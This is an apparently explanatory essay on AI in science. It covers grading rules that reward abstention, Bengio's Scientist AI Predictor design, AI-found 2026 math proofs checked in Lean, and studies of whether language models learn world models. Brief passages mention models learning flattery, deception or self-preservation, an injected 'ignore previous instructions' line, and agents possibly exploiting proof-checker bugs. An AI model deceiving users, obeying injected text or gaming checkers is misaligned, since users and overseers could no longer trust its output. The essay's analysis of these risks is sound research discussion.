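Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented facts scores a 5 or 6.

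Results from two OpenAI models show how much the grading matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below show the results rescored with a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
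| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been right on about 43% of the questions it initially chose to answer. Attempting 62 more per hundred questions added only about six right answers, a success rate of roughly 9%. So GPT-5-mini had some ability to tell which answers to withhold, and ordinary grading penalised it for doing so.

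Kalai and colleagues would tell the model the rule along with the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. A model with confidence p expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p greater than t. At t = 0.75 the cost of a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper has a misprint that gives the cost as 2.) A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 points. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and at t = 0 it costs nothing, which is ordinary grading.

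Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a question about a lift's maximum load. They also want the best-known benchmarks to include these stated penalties, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if doing better on it lowers their scores on everything else.

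### Trying out the rule

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This simple safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

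Next, Kalai and colleagues put the grading rule in the question. With a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score and raised GPT-5's average from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. Under the same penalty, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points when the question left out the rule and 0.22 when it included it. The safeguard seemed to help slightly even when wrong answers carried no penalty, but for that test they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

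The rule alone was not enough when wrong answers carried larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. To follow the rule, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and at these penalties the four models were badly overconfident.

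The experiment also changed only the questions, not the models' training. It shows that ordinary scores would lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard, but not that such scores caused the models' overconfidence. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same post-training, except that one copy would lose points for wrong answers and the other wouldn't. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the penalised copy should abstain more sensibly, including on questions that don't mention a rule. Those questions matter because, as they acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold.

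Another difficulty is that high penalties for wrong answers require very accurate marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an automatic marker can reject a valid answer because it isn't on the list of accepted ones. Suppose t is 0.9 and the marker wrongly rejects 5% of right answers. A model that is 92% sure of its answer should give it, but its chance of getting the point is only 87%, so it would do better to abstain.

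The rule also requires an answer key, and research questions don't have one. "I don't know" is an accurate answer to most of them, but a useful scientist also proposes an explanation, says how uncertain it is and suggests how to check it. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Some developers now rate a wrong answer below no answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Researchers are also studying incentives to abstain, as in *I-CALM* (2026), and some have trained models by rewarding them for stating their confidence accurately.

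### A model that explains text instead of imitating it

A model could follow Kalai's rule and still repeat a popular myth, if it had read the myth often enough to be 95% sure of it. Bengio's "Scientist AI" is meant to deal with this problem too, though he and his colleagues proposed it mainly for safety, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think a model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding a model for pleasing people may teach it to flatter or deceive them. Scientist AI would instead try to understand the world and have no goals of its own in it.

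In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and the world model gives a 70% probability to a chemical leak and 30% to a parasite. Filtering the water has an 80% chance of saving the fish if the cause is a leak, and a 10% chance if it is a parasite. The inference machine should answer that filtering has a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% chance of working. A system that kept only the most probable theory would give 80%. Both parts have to represent uncertainty, because an answer can be overconfident if the system ignores rival theories or exaggerates what one theory implies.

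Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this sketch into a detailed specification in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its main component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second network, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might help explain the matter. The Predictor estimates the probability of these statements and can average its answer over several sets of them.

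Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior (perhaps one that favours simple explanations) and updating on all the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a problem this large. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior.

### One sentence with two tags

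Before training, software would sort everything in the data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the place and date. The difference is easy to see in a single sentence about an imaginary compound:

| | Communication act | Factual statement |
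|---|---|---|
| Form | "The 2019 handbook states: 'Compound K melts at 142 °C.'" | "Compound K melts at 142 °C." |
| What makes it true | The handbook contains the sentence | The compound melts at that temperature |
| Matching question | How likely is the next handbook to give 142 °C? | How likely is K to melt at 142 °C? |

The handbook's sentence enters the data only as a communication act. The factual statement is a hidden variable, which means the data don't contain it and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the factual statement whenever it suggests reasons why the handbook says what it says. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts, even in subjects where nearly all the data are things people have said.

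Suppose a chemist measures K's melting point at 112 °C. An ordinary language model would still tend to give the handbook's more common figure of 142 °C, but the Predictor has to account for both the thermometer reading and the handbook. The handbook may have a misprint, or the chemist's sample may have been impure, since impurities usually lower a melting point. The probability that K melts at 142 °C should fall, but the probability that the next handbook repeats that figure might hardly change.

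The design handles source credibility through tagging. Tags would identify who made each claim, so the Predictor could learn that one handbook is more accurate than another. The same separation should help with documents an agent reads while it works. If a web page contains the sentence "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor would receive it as text on the page and not as an order. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but their proofs don't cover such attacks.

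Their answer to the lack of a world model is the choice of training target. The posterior covers causal models, which specify how each thing depends on others, so an ideal reasoner would know that pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring rain. But the Predictor can only average over explanations that the Explainer generates. Zahavy's objection therefore still applies, because if the Explainer never generated the equivalence principle, the Predictor would be left comparing Newton's theory with versions of it that include an extra planet.

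If the Predictor matches the posterior, it should be calibrated, and the software around it can withhold an answer. Bengio and colleagues also define a failure of caution, which at one setting occurs when the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% to a claim that the ideal reasoner puts below 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones for nearly all the questions people ask it. This convergence is the hard part, and training may not achieve it. The ideal reasoner can also be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

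### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper is about danger. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds any prediction the Predictor itself rates as too risky to release. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C limits how many times larger training can make that share. At every step of training,

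probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous to begin with, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's value depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent,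 because a network that misses a sign of distress in one conversation will tend to miss it in the next, so the true share could be far larger.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training would never reward a Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, a model could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train each Predictor on a fixed set of data and forbid developers to choose between versions based on how each version's forecasts turned out in use. The Predictor would still answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts.

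The wider safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that the ideal reasoner's answers would be safe with the guardrail in place. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within a band, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to develop the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, or one-off honest mistakes. The last exclusion matters in science, where honest mistakes about a drug or a measurement are a much more common problem than hidden agendas.

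### Who verifies the facts, and what it would cost

Bengio and colleagues say the software should treat a record as a communication act, not a factual observation, unless it is a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. They leave some of these choices to the designers, and their own example shows how hard the choices are. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but astronomers inferred it from many measurements rather than measuring it directly, and people disputed it for a long time. Elsewhere in the paper, they say scientific theories should count as communication acts, so that the Predictor doesn't have to treat the current consensus as true.

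Measurements raise the same difficulty, because most of them reach a reader through somebody's report. The junior scientist in Machery's example made up her data, and her spreadsheet would have looked like a table of measurements. If the software tagged the numbers as observations, the Predictor would treat them as certain, and no later evidence could lower their probability. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and suggest checking data for quality and allowing for more uncertainty. A stricter rule could accept only readings straight from trusted instruments, but the Predictor would then have very few facts to check a great many claims against.

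That would matter because reports alone can't show which sources are right. Suppose two sources judge the same list of claims independently, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two sources that are each right only 10% of the time also agree 82% of the time. Someone who saw only their reports could not tell the reliable pair from the unreliable one. A few direct measurements would distinguish the two pairs, as would a prior belief that people are right more often than not.

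Bengio and colleagues reply that claims are connected. A fact about a compound has consequences for other experiments and appears in different words and languages, so a false account should eventually conflict with another claim or result. A single true fact can also explain why many unconnected people say the same thing. This argument is plausible in chemistry, where chemists regularly check claims against measurements. It is weaker for subjects such as people's intentions, which nobody observes directly, and for errors that a whole field shares. Bengio and colleagues accept that their claims about this are assumptions that need testing. They also acknowledge that a network might have knowledge it can't put into words, which its answers would leave out.

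An invented world would make a good test. Researchers could write thousands of tagged reports about it from sources of varying reliability, with measurements for some topics but not others, and then ask the Predictor about claims that nobody had measured. If it gave high probabilities to true claims and low ones to widely repeated errors, even on topics without measurements, it would have learned hidden facts from the reports. If it succeeded only where measurements were plentiful, tagging would be much less useful at the frontier of research.

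This approach could be expensive. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to repeat pretraining from scratch. They argue that the Predictor could learn as much as an ordinary model from the same data and computing, but tagging the data would take extra computing. By a common rule of thumb, a network needs about a third as much computing to read a text as to train on it. If the tagging software were a language model as large as the Predictor, reading the training text would therefore add about a third to the computing needed for training, and writing the tags would add more. A smaller model would be cheaper but would probably make more mistakes. Averaging over many sets of explanations would also make each answer slower and more expensive.

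No one has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI that could be measured. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the tagging software but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 program by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of posterior-seeking training, but it learned the structure of causal networks, a much narrower problem than judging statements in ordinary language. LawZero plans to use the Predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems and to help researchers come up with hypotheses. As a cheaper first step, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on tagged data and checking whether its reasoning becomes more accurate. Other researchers have already added source labels to the training text of ordinary models.

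## The case that AI's scientific results outweigh the limits

While researchers debate how to build or train something better, ordinary language models have begun to make important discoveries. Some people conclude that the dispute over what the models lack matters less than it seemed. They think scientists should be evaluated by their discoveries, and that a system with poor judgement can make discoveries if something else catches its mistakes. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in 2026.

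### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points. If the grid spacing is a fifth of a unit instead, most points have 12 others exactly one unit away, which makes about 6n pairs. Four of the 12 lie along the point's row and column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős chose spacings with more and more such combinations, so his count grew slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the count would fall below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough.

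An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a simpler version of the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

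Erdős's grid points can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept to this number system and used more and more primes. The model fixed the primes and moved through a sequence of ever larger number systems. Roughly, a system of size f gives a set of n = m^f points, each with about k^f others one unit away, so the number of pairs is about

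½ × k^f × m^f = ½ × n^(1 + log k / log m)

The exponent stays the same however large f becomes. Erdős thought a fixed exponent above 1 was impossible, so any fixed excess over 1 refutes his conjecture. If k were 2 and m were 1,000, the exponent would be 1.1. The actual exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised the excess to 0.014.

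Bloom explains that people had missed the counterexample because a mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something nearly everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one and had thought of using larger and larger number systems, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress. Most of the model's written reasoning was an attempt to build a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right experts could have found one in a similar amount of time, but had no reason to get together and look.

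A later experiment suggests the result was more than a lucky guess. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a team of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, reached the same central idea over 15 rounds of exploration.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the proof's mathematical tools were not new, although their use on this problem apparently was. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that this one needs only a few, starting with "look for a counterexample". He was relieved that the model hadn't proved the conjecture, which he thought would have taken a major new idea. Arul Shankar was more impressed, and wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both could be right, because people's original ideas also often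 come from noticing that a known tool fits an unexpected problem.

### Three points that land in one place

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, different points that are close enough together always land in different places. The conjecture held that, for complex numbers, no two points would then land in the same place, however far apart they are.

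Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle. They record that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

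(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, the last line equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in all higher ones.

The map is easy to check but was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that a determinant built from polynomials like these could have well over a thousand varying terms, all of which must cancel. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. He also explains why the map sends three points to the same point. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three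 ways, so multiplication turns three different pairs of factors into the same cubic. With suitable restrictions and a change of variables, this multiplication becomes Alpöge's map. Tao still calls one step a "miracle" because he can verify it but can't fully explain it geometrically.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange between its author, the blogger John D. Cook, and Claude a couple of days after the announcement. Cook asked whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that his premise was wrong and that nobody had found a counterexample. Its knowledge from training was out of date, and it didn't allow for that. The mistake had no effect on the discovery, because anyone who doubts the map can check it by doing the arithmetic.

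### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the attempt raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42% to 67%. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through that proof.

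On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, and of a generalisation, that he had found with Claude. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics, some of it in areas he did not know well. According to the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

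Alpöge published no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day:

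- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical.
- Could it exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted it.

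*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent checkers finished checking the entire proof in under 28 minutes. People could know the proof was correct without understanding it or trusting Claude or Alpöge.

### What a reliable check makes unnecessary

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". "Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive name for a language model, suggesting that it repeats patterns in text without understanding them. That criticism is much weaker if a language model can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

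The argument holds even if the models have all three weaknesses. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 proofs, 999 of them are wrong, and it is equally confident about all of them. A checker that never accepts a false proof will pick out the right one. The model's bad judgement has wasted some computing but put no errors into the literature. Better judgement would shorten the search, which could determine whether a very hard problem is ever solved.

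This changes if the check is sometimes wrong. Suppose an experiment confirms 80% of true ideas but also 5% of false ones. These figures are invented but not unusual for a single laboratory test. By the odds formula for reports, a positive result multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 0.80/0.05 = 16.

| Share of proposed ideas that are true | Accepted ideas that are true, perfect checker | Accepted ideas that are true, one experiment | Experiments per true idea accepted |
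|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1.6% | 1,250 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 14% | 125 |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 64% | 12.5 |

The quality of the proposer affects how much work the search takes and, unless the checker is perfect, whether anyone should believe the results.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

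A proof checker also verifies only the formal proof it is given. OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with that announcement does not correspond to the written one. Even a correct Lean proof would therefore give readers no assurance that the written proof is correct.

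People who check a proof may miss a persuasive error. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has announced a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Failed attempts hardly matter if a program rejects them in half an hour, but a referee might spend weeks on each.

### When the check is an experiment

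In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Marinka Zitnik, Ada Fang and others (2026) contrast biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better computer programs, where a method can generate huge numbers of candidates and score each one at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik and her colleagues say that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

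In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of language-model agents that proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping retinal cells clear away debris. People tested the drugs it suggested on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma, made the cells take up more debris. That confirms an effect on cultured cells, but only a clinical trial, which would take years, could show whether the drug protects anyone's sight.

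Defenders of the argument can reply that scientists already cope with fallible tests by running them in stages. In the worst row of the table, about 51 ideas pass after 1,000 experiments, nearly all of them false. A second test of those 51 leaves about three, and after a third test a surviving idea has an 80% chance of being true. The later stages add only about 54 experiments, so a cheap first screen can make up for a proposer whose ideas are mostly false. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If the cells in the dish differ from those in a living eye, repeating the experiment on more dishes will produce the same wrong answer, just as a second source adds nothing if it copied the first.

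A list of confirmed findings is therefore weak evidence of an AI scientist's ability unless the laboratory also reports how many ideas it tried. A fairer comparison would give a model and a group of specialists the same budget, have an independent laboratory test the ideas each selected, and count how many held up.

Research on AI itself falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because researchers can run many of the experiments on a computer, but some take days and the results can be ambiguous. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Programs can test code fairly easily, so the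 low figure suggests that good tests aren't enough when agents rarely write code that would pass them.

Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to spot the failures. Handing an agent a three-hour task at that rate saves an average of 0.46 × 180 = 83 minutes before checking, if a failed attempt saves nothing. This is worthwhile if a researcher can tell success from failure in less than 83 minutes, ignoring computing costs (the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices). At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. An agent that reliably reported its own failures would remove the need for most of the checking, so that ability is more useful here than in a field with an automatic checker.

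### Answers without understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

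A famous problem is valuable partly because solving it has usually required ideas that help elsewhere. If AI can reach the answer without such ideas, the answer is worth less. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture partly supports this. It revealed an unexpected role for number theory, but brought none of the new geometric tools that Bloom would have expected from a proof. He gives only a "moderated yes" when asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better.

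One answer to the medallists is that people can come to understand a result later, with AI's help. Tao, who signed the declaration, published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample within days of the announcement and used a chatbot to check some of the calculations. The Riemann proof is harder to understand. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks it last of three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people have digested them. But it is quickly getting shorter. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the 17 million lines in about 76,000. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, was already 265 pages long, but it relied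 on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Some discoveries are also useful before anyone understands them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained how it relieves pain. This is a good argument in medicine, where a patient mainly wants a drug that works. But medicine is also where checks are slowest and least certain, so the argument that AI's results can be checked externally is weakest in the field where an answer without an explanation would do the most good.

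In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess has a rule for who has won, but mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, as do scientists in much of their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, success at proofs is poor evidence that a model can choose a research programme or interpret a confusing result.

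The boundary between the two kinds of task can move. Mathematics relied on human referees for most of its history, until Lean let computers do much of their work. AI can also criticise work that no program can check. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, on the day Alpöge released his proof. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. But a reader can confirm an error in a proof once someone points it out, whereas there is no such test for whether a question was worth asking. People supplied the question in all three of the year's famous results, so Collins could still call the problems closed.

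Erdős had asked for a proof or a disproof, and the unit distance model itself made the important choice to spend most of its effort on the side that almost every expert thought was wrong.

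## Do language models learn how the world works?

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof did not need to know whether the model that wrote it understood geometry. A biologist who asks a model which of ten experiments to run has no such check. The advice depends on what each experiment would do, and the only way to find out is to run it. People usually frame this as the question of whether a language model has a world model, but the term is vague. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. In disputes about language models it covers three different claims. A network that gives driving directions illustrates them:

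| Claim | In the driving example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs obey the world's rules | Every turn it suggests follows a real street | Compare the outputs with a map |
| Its internal states encode the world's state and drive its outputs | Something inside it records where the car is, and changing that record changes the directions | Read the record, then edit it |
| It can predict the effects of new interventions | When a bridge closes, it finds a way round | Change the world and ask again |

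A network that had memorised a million taxi journeys might never suggest an impossible turn, yet still be useless for planning routes after a bridge closed. Scientists mostly need predictions about new interventions, because an experiment is an intervention whose result nobody knows yet.

### A board inside a network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. In experiments published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network learned to suggest moves that were almost always legal.

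Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate program that learns to read some quantity from a network's internal activity, and the probe could identify which discs were where. That alone didn't show that the network used this information, so they edited the internal activity to describe a different board. The moves the network suggested changed to suit the new board. This is good evidence that the network's internal states encoded the board and that the network used them to choose its moves.

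A probe's results depend partly on what the researcher looks for. Neel Nanda and colleagues got different results from Othello probes when they described the board relative to the player about to move instead of by disc colour.

A 2024 study of New York taxi journeys was less encouraging. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the journeys as sequences of turns. The networks gave accurate directions, but the street map implied by those directions was incoherent, and the networks did badly when they had to take detours. This can happen when a network treats two different junctions as the same. If most taxis turn north at both, the error might not affect ordinary journeys, but when a closed road forces the car to turn south, the network can give directions for the wrong place.

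### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's laws, which explain them. Zahavy cites this experiment. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights, and its only task was to predict each planet's next position.

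Its predictions one step ahead were very accurate, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what else the network could do with what it had learned. Someone who understands Newton's physics needs only a few examples to pick up a new problem in it, because their inductive bias favours the right kind of answer. The new problem was the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

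F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces for the planets in our own solar system and trained it a little further. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. If the network had learned a law of gravity, the program should have recovered the same law from any sample of its predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, including these two:

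F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The upper formula does not include distance, so under that law the Sun would pull on the Earth equally hard from any distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

That comparison makes the simple method look better than it is. A planet's path does not reveal its mass, because gravity accelerates light and heavy bodies equally, so no network could calculate the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two true forces from each test orbit, which are enough to determine the masses' contribution and leave only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the formula for its predictions was still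 wrong because the force decreased exponentially with distance.

The orbit test is harder than checking whether outputs obey the rules, but it doesn't quite test new interventions, because nobody moved a planet or changed the strength of gravity. The network had to answer a new question about the same world, and it couldn't reuse what it had learned to do so.

### Enough of the board to choose a move

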